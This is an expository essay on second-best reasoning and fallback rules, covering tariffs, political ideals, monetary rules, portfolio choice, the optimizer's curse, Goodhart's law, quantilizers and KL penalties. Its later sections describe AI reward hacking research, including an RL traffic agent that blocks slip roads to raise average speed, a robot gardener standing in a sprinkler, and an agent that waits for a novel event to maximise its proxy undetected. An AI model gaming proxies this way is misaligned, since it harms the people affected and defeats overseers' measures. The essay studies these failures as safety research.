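The country does best with a 33 percent tariff on Y, which recovers about a fifth of the loss from the tariff on Z. Setting both tariffs at 100 percent would be worse than leaving Y alone, so one distortion does not justify adding another of arbitrary size. The country would do better still if the government could remove the tariff on Z.

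### How the parts interact

In *What is the Fallacy of Approximation?*, Hammerton and Patra adapt a medical example from the philosopher David Estlund. One patient has a sprained ankle and dry eyes, and his doctor prescribes a rub and eye drops. The two treatments work independently, so if the pharmacy has run out of the drops, he should still use the rub. Another patient needs pill A for a critical heart condition and pill B to control A's debilitating side effects. Because these treatments interact, if she can get only one of them, taking it may be a bad idea.

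Daoust (2024), in *What Second-Best Epistemology Could Be*, lists some signs that two things interact. They may work better together, like a car and petrol; they may be substitutes, like two cars for a commuter who needs only one; or they may spoil each other, like driving and drinking. In each case, the agent can't choose the best amount of one without considering the other.

Sudden jumps in value also make partial compliance risky. Hammerton and Patra imagine a saver whose adviser recommends paying an extra $1,000 into a retirement fund, but who has only $900. If the government matches each dollar up to $1,000, paying in $900 is sensible. If it adds $1,000 only when the saver pays in at least that much, he gets nothing for his $900 and would have done better to keep the money. Lipsey and Lancaster's theorem assumes that small changes in the amounts produce small changes in value, so it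 does not cover this kind of case. It also does not strictly cover Procrastinate, who has only a few separate options. Wiens argues that this assumption makes the theorem surprising, because people expect getting closer to the ideal to be safe when value does not jump.

The theorem is easy to overstate. Hammerton and Patra criticise philosophers who read it as saying that the second-best option must differ from the ideal in every respect. It shows only that an agent cannot assume the remaining conditions still hold. Nor does it say how much she loses by keeping to them anyway. Daoust has an example in which a person's welfare from apples, bananas and cherries is $ab + bc + ca$, subject to the limit

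$$a + b^2c^2 + \frac{b^2 + c^2}{4} = 1$$

A new constraint then doubles the ideal exchange rate between apples and cherries. The person can still satisfy the ideal condition for bananas and cherries, and the last row of the table shows the result if they do.

| Plan | Apples | Bananas | Cherries | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.577 | 0.668 | 0.668 | 1.218 |
| Best under the new constraint | 0.328 | 0.626 | 0.946 | 1.108 |
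| Keeping the other ideal condition | 0.300 | 0.790 | 0.790 | 1.097 |

Keeping the other condition is a mistake, but it reduces the welfare still available by only 1 percent. The constraint itself causes a loss ten times as large. Someone who found the best plan too hard to calculate could reasonably settle for the one in the last row, although the loss might be much larger with other functions.

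### From tariffs to political ideals

Wiens argues that the theorem applies to political ideals, though many political philosophers have thought it affects only the choice of policies. He imagines a theorist who values a society by multiplying its levels of equality, freedom and security, $e \times f \times s$, subject to the constraint $f + e^2s^2 = 1$. An ideal society has $f$ at about 0.67 and both $e$ and $s$ at about 0.76. He then supposes that something prevents the ideal balance between freedom and security, and concludes that the theorist should not aim for the ideal balance between freedom and equality either, even if nothing prevents it.

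His example does not really show this, because both ideal balances reduce to the same equation, $f = 2e^2s^2$, so any society that breaks one must break the other. Daoust's fruit example is a better illustration because the remaining condition can still be met. The flaw does not affect Wiens's broader claim, which follows from the general theorem whenever a theory ranks societies by criteria that interact in the right way.

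Wiens also points out that the theorem applies only to some obstacles. If circumstances merely limit one criterion, such as equality, the best trade-off between the others stays the same, but the best amounts of them can change. In his example, if equality cannot exceed 0.6, security should rise to about 0.96. A government that kept both freedom and security at their ideal levels would achieve a value of about 0.30, when it could have achieved 0.38. Copying the ideal amounts can therefore fail even where Wiens's version of the theorem does not apply.

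Schwarz, in *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best*, replies that the theorem may not apply to things that are good in themselves. He thinks that if such goods contribute independently to total value, and more of each is always better, the best achievable state may well be the one closest to the ideal in terms of those goods. This seems right if closeness is measured by total value lost, but then it is nearly true by definition, because the state that loses the least value is the best one. An agent would still need to know how much each good is worth, and the things she can control, such as tariffs or hours of work, are rarely good in themselves.

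*Assessing Ideal Theories* accepts that an ideal can still be an appropriate target for reform. For example, a hospital can aim to give every patient the full treatment while recognising that half the treatment may be worse than none.

### When partial compliance is a good bet

An agent who knew exactly how value depended on her options could calculate the best one and would not need to ask which was most like the ideal. Hammerton and Patra therefore treat approximation as a way of making an educated guess. Suppose a doctor sends a patient pills for two minor, unrelated conditions, and the patient loses the instructions on how best to use them. If the patient knows the dose and expects each pill to help independently, he can reasonably guess that taking both is better than taking one, and that taking one is better than taking none. His guess relies on what he knows about unrelated conditions,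 and it could be wrong.

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng offered a more ambitious defence in 1977. He argued that if a government cannot correct one distortion and doesn't know in which direction to adjust its other policies, it should keep to the ideal rule elsewhere. Suppose the best setting is equally likely to be 2 units above or below the ideal rule, and the loss is the square of the distance from the best setting. Keeping to the rule loses 4 either way. Moving 2 units up loses either nothing or 16, an average of 8.

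Ng assumes that losses grow faster as policy gets further from the best setting, and Lipsey objects that they may not. If the loss in the example could never exceed 6, moving 2 units would cause an average loss of 3, so the government should move even though it would be guessing the direction. In Lipsey's tariff model, the harm from each further increase in a tariff does eventually start to shrink, but with equal spending on the three goods and no tariff on the other import, this happens only once the tariff passes about 106 percent. So the model supports Ng's assumption more than Lipsey suggests, at least for moderate tariffs.

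*Generality Versus Context-Specificity* raises another objection, arguing that Ng's own assumptions favour keeping the status quo, which may already be far from the ideal rule. If an official inherits imperfect policies and doesn't know whether a reform would help, the fact that it follows from the ideal rule may not be enough reason to make it.

Lipsey thinks economists can still give useful advice about particular problems with limited goals, such as reducing emissions by a set amount at the lowest cost. They can measure the main effects and watch for side effects elsewhere. He doubts that any general rule for piecemeal improvement exists, partly because real economies have so many distortions.

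### Interest rates and the economy's hidden quantities

A central bank faces a different obstacle, because the rule it would like to follow refers to quantities that nobody can observe. In 1993 the economist John Taylor proposed a simple formula for setting the short-term interest rate $i$, all in percent:

$$i = r^* + \pi + 0.5(\pi - \pi^*) + 0.5y$$

Here $\pi$ is inflation and $\pi^*$ is its target. The output gap, $y$, is the percentage by which the economy's output exceeds the level it can sustain. The *natural rate of interest*, $r^*$, is the inflation-adjusted interest rate that would keep output at that level and inflation stable. Taylor set both $r^*$ and $\pi^*$ at 2. Other versions of the rule replace the output gap with the gap between unemployment and its *natural rate*, the rate at which inflation would stay stable.

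Economists can only estimate the natural rates and the sustainable level of output, and they often revise their estimates years later. If inflation is 3 percent and the bank believes output is 1 percent below its sustainable level, the rule recommends an interest rate of 5 percent. If output is really 2 percent above that level, the rate should have been 6.5 percent. Anyone can use the formula, but a wrong estimate leads directly to a wrong rate.

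Orphanides (2001), in *Monetary Policy Rules Based on Real-Time Data*, examined how much this matters. He reconstructed the information the US Federal Reserve had when it set interest rates between 1987 and 1992, and worked out what Taylor's rule would have recommended. These recommendations differed considerably from the ones the rule gives with later, revised data, which no central bank could have followed at the time. Studies that used the revised data also gave a misleading picture of how the Federal Reserve had behaved.

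One response is to remove the unobservable quantities from the rule. Orphanides and Williams (2002), in *Robust Monetary Policy Rules with Unknown Natural Rates*, recommended *difference rules*, which tell the bank how much to change the interest rate from its current level. A simple version is

$$i_t = i_{t-1} + a(\pi_t - \pi^*) - b(u_t - u_{t-1})$$

where $u_t$ is unemployment in the current quarter, and $a$ and $b$ are positive numbers. The bank raises the rate when inflation is above target and lowers it when unemployment is rising. It needs no estimate of either natural rate.

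Suppose the natural rate of unemployment is 6 percent, but the bank thinks it is 4 percent. Unemployment is steady at 5 percent. Under a rule based on the level of unemployment, the bank thinks the economy is weak and holds interest rates down, although the economy is overheating. Under the difference rule, the bank sees that unemployment has not changed and keeps raising interest rates as long as inflation stays above target. Orphanides and Williams used their model to examine how mistakes about natural rates might have contributed to the high inflation and unemployment of the 1970s.

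The difference rule ignores information that would be valuable if the bank could trust it. To compare the harm from trusting this information too much with the harm from trusting it too little, Orphanides and Williams simulated rules in a model of the US economy fitted to data from 1969 to 2002. They found that a bank does much worse by underestimating how wrong its natural-rate estimates are than by overestimating it. The rules that did best with accurate estimates did especially badly when the estimates were poor.

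A much simpler calculation shows where this asymmetry comes from. Suppose the bank should ideally move its interest rate one for one with the true gap in the economy, which averages zero and has a variance of 4. The bank sees only an estimate, which equals the true gap plus an unrelated error with variance $\sigma^2$. If it moves its rate by $k$ times the estimate, the average squared mistake in its policy is

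$$4(1-k)^2 + k^2\sigma^2$$

The first term is the loss from responding too weakly to the true gap, and the second is the loss from responding to the error.

| Response to the estimate ($k$) | Loss if the error variance is 1 | Loss if the error variance is 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, as in the ideal rule | 1.0 | 9.0 |
| 0.8, the best response if the variance is 1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 0.31, the best response if the variance is 9 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
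| 0, ignoring the estimate | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The bank does well by imitating the ideal rule when its estimates are good, but it would do better to ignore them when they are poor. Wrongly trusting poor estimates adds an avoidable 3.1 to the bank's loss, compared with only 1.2 for wrongly distrusting good ones.

### How much does simplicity cost?

Even with reliable data, a central bank might worry that a rule with two or three terms leaves out too much. In *Optimal Simple and Implementable Monetary and Fiscal Rules*, Schmitt-Grohé and Uribe (2007) measured how much worse such rules perform in a model economy where firms change their prices only occasionally. Their benchmark was the *Ramsey policy*, the best policy a government could commit to in the model if it could respond to everything that happens there.

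They called a rule simple if it used only a few variables that policymakers can readily observe, such as inflation, output and government debt. To count as implementable, it also had to lead to a single stable outcome, rather than one of several depending on people's expectations. The interest rate had to stay safely above zero, which they checked by requiring its average to be at least two standard deviations above zero. They considered only moderate coefficients, since politicians would find it hard to explain a rule that reacted sharply to small changes. This definition of "implementable" is more specific than the earlier one, but it has the same purpose of excluding rules that work only on paper.

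To compare a rule with the Ramsey policy, they asked what share of consumption people would give up under the Ramsey policy before they were no better off than under the rule. If $c^R_t$ and $h^R_t$ are consumption and hours of work under the Ramsey policy, and $c_t$ and $h_t$ are the same quantities under the rule, the cost of the rule is the share $\lambda$ that satisfies

$$E\sum_t \beta^t\, U\big((1-\lambda)c^R_t,\, h^R_t\big) = E\sum_t \beta^t\, U(c_t, h_t)$$

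where $U$ is the satisfaction people get in each period and $\beta$ is the weight they give to the next period relative to the current one. A $\lambda$ of 0.001 would mean that people lose the equivalent of 0.1 percent of their consumption by living under the simpler rule.

The best simple rules achieved almost the same welfare as the Ramsey policy. The strength of the response to inflation made little difference to welfare as long as it kept the economy stable, but responding to output could reduce welfare significantly. Taylor's rule responds to the output gap, so a rule without that response looked less like standard policy but could perform better in the model.

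A rule can therefore be far simpler than the ideal policy and still produce almost the same results. But Schmitt-Grohé and Uribe built their model economy, so they knew its structure exactly and could choose the rule's coefficients to suit it, which a real central bank can't do. Their result suggests that a simple rule need not perform much worse than the ideal policy, while Orphanides and Williams show why it can matter a great deal which variables the rule responds to.

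### Equal shares or an estimated optimum

An investor choosing a portfolio faces the same difficulty with estimates. In the standard theory, which the economist Harry Markowitz introduced in 1952, she should weigh the average return of her portfolio against its variance. If $\mu$ lists the expected returns of the assets above a safe rate, $\Sigma$ contains their variances and covariances, and $\gamma$ is her aversion to risk, the ideal weights are

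$$w = \frac{1}{\gamma}\Sigma^{-1}\mu$$

She doesn't know $\mu$ or $\Sigma$. With 25 assets, she has to estimate 25 expected returns and 325 variances and covariances. With 50 assets, the total rises from 350 numbers to 1,325. She could avoid these estimates by using the *1/N rule*, which puts an equal share of her money in each asset. The rule ignores everything she might know about the assets and would match the ideal portfolio only by coincidence.

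DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared dividing money equally among assets with 14 models for choosing portfolio weights. The models included the standard theory and several extensions designed to reduce estimation errors. For each month in seven sets of market data, they estimated the weights from returns over a preceding window, typically 120 months, and recorded the portfolio's return that month. They therefore always judged a portfolio on returns that had not been used to choose it.

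None of the 14 models consistently beat equal shares on Sharpe ratio, certainty-equivalent return or turnover. The Sharpe ratio is the average return above the safe rate divided by its standard deviation. The certainty-equivalent return is the certain return that an investor would accept in place of the risky portfolio, and turnover is how much she has to trade to keep her weights up to date.

DeMiguel and his co-authors also calculated that, with figures typical of the US stock market, the standard theory would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to beat equal shares with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months (500 years) with 50. Expected returns are especially hard to estimate because prices move so much. If a stock gains an average of 0.5 percent a month with a standard deviation of 5 percent, the standard error of the estimated average after ten years is still about 0.46 percent,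 almost as large as the average.

Kritzman, Page and Turkington (2010), in *In Defense of Optimization*, thought this comparison was unfair to optimisation because it estimated expected returns from short periods of data. Ten good years for one type of share can make it look like a much better investment than it is, and the formula then puts too much money into it. When they used longer histories or plausible assumptions about expected returns, optimised portfolios usually beat equally weighted ones.

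This reply defends the formula but accepts much of the case against recent estimates. An investor who assumes plausible returns is also using a fallback, since she has replaced quantities she cannot measure with more stable figures. The main disagreement between the two papers is whether she should then optimise. She has good reason to if she can estimate the risks fairly well, because equal shares take no account of risks or returns. If she has thousands of assets and a short history, equal shares are harder to beat.

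Equal shares also depend on how the assets are listed. An investor offered nine technology funds and one bond fund would put 90 percent of her money into technology. If the provider split the bond fund into nine identical ones, the portion in technology would fall to 50 percent, although nothing about the investments had changed. Laplace's rule has the same weakness when someone divides one state of the world into several.

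### Bias and estimation error

Statisticians describe the common problem in these cases by dividing a method's average squared error into parts:

$$\text{expected squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance} + \text{noise}$$

*Bias* is how far the method's average answer is from the truth. *Variance* is how much its answers would change across samples of data. The noise is unpredictable, so no method can remove it. Equal shares may have a large bias, but they have no variance from estimation because they do not use the data. Estimated optimal weights may have little bias but so much variance that they do worse than equal shares.

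Suppose an employer wants to predict applicants' performance from two unrelated test scores whose correct weights are 0.6 and 0.4. If she gives each score a weight of 0.5, her squared error from the wrong weights is 0.02. If she instead estimates the weights from past employees by least squares, and the scores and the noise each have a variance of 1, she needs records of about 100 people to reduce her expected error to the same level. If the correct weights are 0.9 and 0.1, equal weighting does much worse, and she needs only about ten records to match it.

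Psychologists found examples of this long before the portfolio studies. Hertwig, Leuker and colleagues (2022), in *Studies in Ecological Rationality*, report that Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan showed in 1974 that equal weights can predict surprisingly well, and under some conditions more accurately than weights fitted to data. Hertwig and colleagues list features of a problem that affect how well simple methods do, including how much data is available and how strongly the clues overlap. If two test scores measure nearly the same thing, an employer loses little by weighting them equally, and would have trouble estimating their separate effects anyway.

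The ideal solution can also be a poor guide in strategic choices. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player could gain by changing only their own. Hertwig and colleagues point out that an equilibrium strategy is sure to be optimal only if the other players follow the equilibrium too. As with Procrastinate, a player who does her part of the plan may do badly if the rest isn't carried out, in this case by her opponent. A simpler approach is to apply Laplace's rule to the opponent's possible actions.

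Mousavi and Gigerenzer (2017), in *Heuristics are Tools for Uncertainty*, argue that economists are wrong to see simple rules merely as the result of people's mental limits. They distinguish risk, where the options, consequences and probabilities are known, from uncertainty, where at least some of them are not. A gambler at a roulette wheel can calculate the best bet, but an entrepreneur launching a new product often can't, and a simple rule may serve her better than an elaborate model whose inputs she has to guess. They add that a simple rule's success depends on where it is used.

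*The Epistemology of Second Best* argues that more knowledge need not improve decisions, even if acquiring it takes no resources. The central bank calculation suggests a qualification, because a bank that knew the size of its errors would always do best by responding to the estimate at least a little, however poor the estimate was. Having the information harms the bank only if the bank gives it too much weight.

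In practice, the agent also has to estimate the right weight. Several of the models that DeMiguel and his co-authors tested were meant to correct for unreliable data by moderating extreme estimates, but even these did not consistently beat equal shares. An investor with good evidence about how reliable her estimates are can choose a point between the two extremes, but without that evidence she has to decide how much to trust her data before she can use it.

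## Should an agent maximise a measurable stand-in for its objective?

Often an agent cannot measure its objective before acting. The most common fallback is then to pick a *proxy*, something measurable that tends to rise with the objective, and maximise it. A traffic authority that wants shorter journeys maximises average speed. An engineer who wants safe drinking water picks the filter that produces the clearest water. This rule is easy to use because the agent only has to score each option and choose the highest.

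Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, objects to using any single score when lives are at stake. Philosophers have proved that no complete ranking of possible populations can satisfy certain sets of principles that most people find compelling, so any single score must violate at least one principle in each set. He would let a system leave some pairs of outcomes unranked. The system then needs another rule for those pairs. Eckersley's suggestions include doing nothing, asking a human and choosing at random, but he admits that none is ideal.

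Maximising a score can go wrong even where a single score makes sense. Measurements contain random errors, and the highest-scoring option is likely to be one whose errors raised its score. Some acts also raise the score while doing worse on the target objective, and a thorough search for high scores will tend to find them.

### The optimiser's curse

Suppose a charity compares two projects that are each worth 10, though it doesn't know this. Its estimate of each project is equally likely to be 8 or 12, so neither estimate is biased. The charity funds the project with the higher estimate. Both estimates are 8 only a quarter of the time, so the higher estimate averages 11, which is 1 more than the project is worth. With ten such projects, the highest estimate would average almost 12.

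Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave this effect its name. It follows from a short argument. Let $\mu_i$ be the true value of option $i$ and $V_i$ an unbiased estimate of it. Let $i^*$ be the option with the highest estimate, and $b$ the option that is really best. The highest estimate is never below the estimate for $b$, so

$$E[V_{i^*}] \ge E[V_b] = \mu_b \ge E[\mu_{i^*}]$$

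The highest estimate is therefore, on average, at least as high as the true value of the option it belongs to, and strictly higher if another option sometimes gets a higher estimate than $b$.

*Optimizer's curse*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Smith and Winkler's example of three options, all worth zero. If the errors in the estimates are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85. The curse weakens as the options become easier to tell apart. The table gives results for three options with evenly spaced true values, in standard deviations of the error.

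| Gap between true values | Chance of choosing the best option | Average disappointment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.07 |

These figures come from Smith and Winkler's (2007) *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*. A simulation error made the curse look much milder in the original paper, which gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 for a gap of 1.

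The charity may still have chosen well. In *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman stresses that the forecast is too optimistic, but the decision is not necessarily wrong. He agrees with a reader who compares the problem to the winner's curse in bidding for contracts, where the firm with the lowest bid has probably underestimated its costs. If the charity must fund one of its two projects, it loses nothing by picking the one with the higher estimate, but it could lose a lot by using that estimate to decide whether to fund any project at all.

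The choice itself can be wrong when some estimates are less reliable than others. Suppose the true values of projects have an average of $m$ and a variance of $\tau^2$, and an estimate $V$ has an error variance of $\sigma^2$. With normal distributions, the best guess at the project's value is

$$m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}(V-m)$$

If $m$ is 0 and $\tau^2$ is 1, a well-studied project with an estimate of 2 and an error variance of 0.25 is worth about 1.6. A speculative project with an estimate of 3 and an error variance of 4 is worth only 0.6. A charity that maximises the raw estimate would pick the speculative project. To correct its estimates, the charity must know how good such projects usually are and how large its errors tend to be. It may know neither if it never learns how its projects turned out.

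### When a high score is a bad sign

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. *Goodhart's law* now refers to the tendency of proxies to fail once someone optimises them. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four ways this can happen. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) and *Embedded Agency* (2019) both summarise them.

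*Embedded Agency* gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Height is only loosely related to skill, so the tallest candidates will usually be less skilled than their height suggests. This is *regressional* failure, which includes the optimiser's curse. In *extremal* failure, the relationship itself changes at high scores, as it would if the tallest candidate had a growth disorder that made running painful. The failure is *causal* if a coach gives his players thicker soles, which raises their measured height without improving their play. If candidates hear about the rule and lie about their height, the failure is *adversarial*. A manager whose pay depends on a proxy has a similar reason to distort it.

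*Embedded Agency* considers the regressional form the easiest to fix, because a Bayesian correction like the one above deals with it. The extremal form is harder because it may occur without any warning sign. To see the difference, suppose the true quality of the engineer's filter designs has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. She scores each design by the clarity of its water and picks the one with the highest score. In the first case, her test is noisy, with a random error as large as the real variation in quality. In the second, the test is exact for ordinary designs, but one design in a thousand adds a toxic chemical that makes the water sparkle, which gives it a score of 10 despite a true quality of −5.

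| Designs tested | Noisy test: average winning score | Noisy test: average true quality | Fooled test: average winning score | Fooled test: average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 7.5 | −2.0 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 10.0 | −5.0 |

The noisy test exaggerates the winner's quality, but testing more designs still helps. With the test that a chemical can fool, testing more designs helps at first and then becomes disastrous. Yet if the engineer checked both tests on randomly chosen designs, the one that can be fooled would look better, because its scores have a correlation of 0.89 with true quality, compared with 0.71 for the noisy test. A proxy's average accuracy on ordinary options is therefore a poor guide to how it will perform when someone searches hard for the maximum.

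El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the result of optimising a proxy depends on the tail of the discrepancy between proxy and target, meaning how often very large discrepancies occur. They call Goodhart's law weak when further optimisation is useless for the target and strong when it is harmful. The toxic filters are an example of the strong law.

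In 2023, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton found the same rise and fall in language models when they optimised a simple reward function and scored the results with a separate "real" one. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) describes the resulting curve as roughly an upside-down parabola.

### Drawing from the top instead of taking the top

An agent that suspects its proxy can optimise it less. The AI researcher Jessica Taylor gave this idea a precise form, the *quantilizer*, in a paper published in 2016. A quantilizer chooses an act as follows:

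1. Its designer supplies a base distribution $D$ over acts that she trusts, such as how likely a competent person would be to do each one.
2. It ranks the acts by their proxy score.
3. Starting from the top, it collects acts until their total probability under $D$ reaches a chosen fraction $q$.
4. It draws one of these acts at random, in proportion to their probabilities under $D$.

Each act that falls entirely within the top fraction has its probability divided by $q$. If the last act straddles the cut-off, only part of its probability counts, so it gets less than that. Every other act gets zero. The quantilizer's probability $Q(a)$ of choosing any act $a$ therefore satisfies

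$$Q(a) \le \frac{D(a)}{q}$$

If a person would do some harmful act once in 1,000 occasions, a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ does it at most once in 100, however high its proxy score. A maximiser that ranks the act first does it every time. The same limit applies to average harm. If $c(a)$ is the cost of an act and is never negative, then

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \le \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a)$$

so a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ does at most ten times as much expected harm as the base distribution. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), in which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute announced Taylor's work, reports that no other strategy with the same limit on cost does better.

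If the engineer's base distribution picks a filter design at random, she can use a quantilizer even with the test that toxic designs fool.

| Fraction $q$ | Chance of a toxic design | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no selection) | 0.1% | 0.0 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 1.7 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 1.9 |
| 0.001 | 100% | −5.0 |

She could gain a good deal from the test while keeping the risk to 1 percent, but she needs some idea of how common toxic designs are to choose $q$ well. If they made up a tenth of the base distribution, a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ would pick one every time. The bound limits risk only in proportion to the base distribution's own risk. If that distribution causes a catastrophe once in a million choices, the bound for $q = 0.01$ still allows one in ten thousand.

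Repeated choices weaken the bound further. If an agent makes ten choices in a row and applies $q = 0.1$ to each, the probability of a harmful sequence can rise by a factor of up to ten billion. Applying the rule once to whole plans limits the increase to a factor of ten, but the designer then needs a trustworthy distribution over plans. MIRI concedes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games and in settings where ordinary acts tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

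The limit on cost also assumes that the proxy never understates how good an act is. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, drops this assumption. Suppose human demonstrators do some unmeasured good in their low-scoring acts that makes up for unmeasured harm in their high-scoring ones. A quantilizer picks only from the high-scoring acts, so it keeps the harm and loses the good that offset it. Carey shows that if the proxy can understate value by any amount but overstate it only up to a limit, either maximising the proxy or imitating the demonstrators gives the best guarantee, rather than anything in between. If both errors are unlimited, only imitation has a guarantee.

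Carey also tested quantilizers in three simple games. In one, the target was to drive a car up to a finishing line, and the proxy was how far right the car was. The others used a hopping robot, rewarded by the proxy for leaning forward, and a pinball table on which a player could score indefinitely by trapping the ball. In all three, agents trained to maximise the proxy exploited it, and the quantilizers outperformed them. Compared with plain imitation, the quantilizers did substantially better only with the hopping robot, at $q = 0.01$, and somewhat worse in the other two games. The abstract's claim that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks" is therefore too generous. In theory, the method should have done best at pinball, the only game where its guarantee applied, but the quantilizers had to learn from a few hundred recorded games instead of the true base distribution.

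*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies the idea to an agent that can stay in any state but sees false rewards in some of them. The agent visits every state, then settles in one chosen at random from those whose observed reward is above a threshold. If 1 percent of states give false rewards, the recommended threshold is 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent's regret is small when false rewards are rare, because most of the states above the threshold have truly high rewards.

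### Staying close to a reference policy

Developers of language models usually limit optimisation by charging a penalty for unusual behaviour. They start with a *reference policy* $\beta$, which gives the probability of each act, and look for a new policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$E_\pi[\text{proxy}] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\beta), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\beta) = \sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\beta(a)}$$

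The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the policies are the same and grows as $\pi$ favours acts that are rare under $\beta$. The best policy multiplies each act's reference probability by $e^{\text{proxy}/\lambda}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1.

This differs from a quantilizer because a high enough score can overcome the penalty. Suppose a harmful act has a reference probability of 0.001 and scores 10, while every other act scores 0. With $\lambda = 5$, the agent does the harmful act 0.7 percent of the time. This rises to 13 percent with $\lambda = 2$ and 96 percent with $\lambda = 1$. A quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ would do it 1 percent of the time, however high the act scored.

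*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines both proxies and reward hacking relative to a reference policy. A reward function is a proxy only if it has a positive correlation $r$ with the true reward across the situations and acts that arise under that policy. *Reward hacking* occurs when an agent optimised for the proxy gets less true reward than the reference policy does. An agent that improves only slightly on the reference policy is therefore not reward hacking, though its performance is mediocre.

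They measure distance with the $\chi^2$ divergence between the policies' *occupancy measures*, which record how often each combination of situation and act occurs. Let $\Delta_{\text{true}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{proxy}}$ be the new policy's gains over the reference policy, in standard deviations of each reward under the reference policy. As long as the new policy never does anything that the reference policy never does,

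$$\Delta_{\text{true}} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\Delta_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

The proxy has one part that follows the true reward and another that is unrelated to it under the reference policy. A new policy can gain from the unrelated part only by changing how often states and actions occur, and $\chi^2$ limits that gain. Any remaining proxy gain must come from the true reward.

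In the filter example, $r$ is 0.89. Drawing from the top tenth of designs gives a divergence of 9, and the theorem guarantees an improvement of about 0.45 standard deviations, though the actual improvement is 1.7. Always choosing a toxic design gives a divergence of 999, and the guarantee falls to −5.1, close to the actual result of −4.9. KL divergence would rise only from 2.3 to 6.9 between these cases, so a KL penalty is much weaker against acts that were very rare.

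Laidlaw and colleagues tested penalties in five environments. In a traffic simulator, the target was to reduce total commuting time and the proxy was average speed. An agent trained on the proxy alone learned to block the motorway slip roads with the cars it controlled, so motorway traffic flowed freely while other drivers waited indefinitely to join. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy prioritised saving money on insulin. In a pandemic simulation, the proxy omitted the political cost of decisions. A robot gardener could earn proxy reward by standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes looked watered. In the last environment, they trained a chatbot with a small model of human preferences as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, using the best penalty strength for each method.

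| Method | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Diabetes (thousands) | Chatbot | Gardener |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL penalty on acts | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| $\chi^2$ penalty on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 | 9.17 |
| Trained on true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not run | 8.54 |

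For the chatbot, comparing occupancy is the same as comparing acts, but elsewhere the two can differ greatly. In the diabetes simulation, giving slightly less insulin each time looks almost normal when each dose is judged alone, yet it eventually takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. The $\chi^2$ penalty recovered about 85 percent of the possible improvement for traffic and diabetes, but only 11 percent for the pandemic.

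These results are good evidence that a penalty can prevent disaster, but they somewhat overstate how well the method works, because someone had to look at the true reward to find the best penalty strength. A designer could instead use the strength given by the theorem, but that depends on $r$, which she can estimate only if she can measure the target on at least a sample of ordinary behaviour. A traffic authority could do that by timing real journeys, but the parents choosing a school could not.

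### Why closeness may not be safe

Laidlaw and colleagues guarantee improvement over the reference policy. In practice, that policy is usually a model that imitates people, and Cohen and colleagues argue that staying close to the model doesn't keep an agent close to the people. Suppose a person would never send a certain email, but the imitator is uncertain about this and gives it a probability of one in a million. An agent that sends the email with the same probability has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the person.

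Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable hypothesis about how people behave and gives more weight to simpler ones. For any hypothesis that fits the data so far, another makes the same predictions until some new kind of event occurs, and then predicts that the person will maximise the proxy. Until such an event happens, both fit the data equally well, and the second is less likely only because it takes longer to describe. If describing the event, the proxy and the switch takes 30 extra bits, the imitator gives at least $2^{-30}$ of its belief, about one part in a billion, to people behaving this way. An agent can then wait for the event and maximise the proxy for the rest of its life, and its total KL divergence from the imitator will be at most $\log 2^{30}$, or about 21.

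More training data hardly helps. As the data grows, the simplest event that has not yet happened becomes more complex, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare the problem to self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

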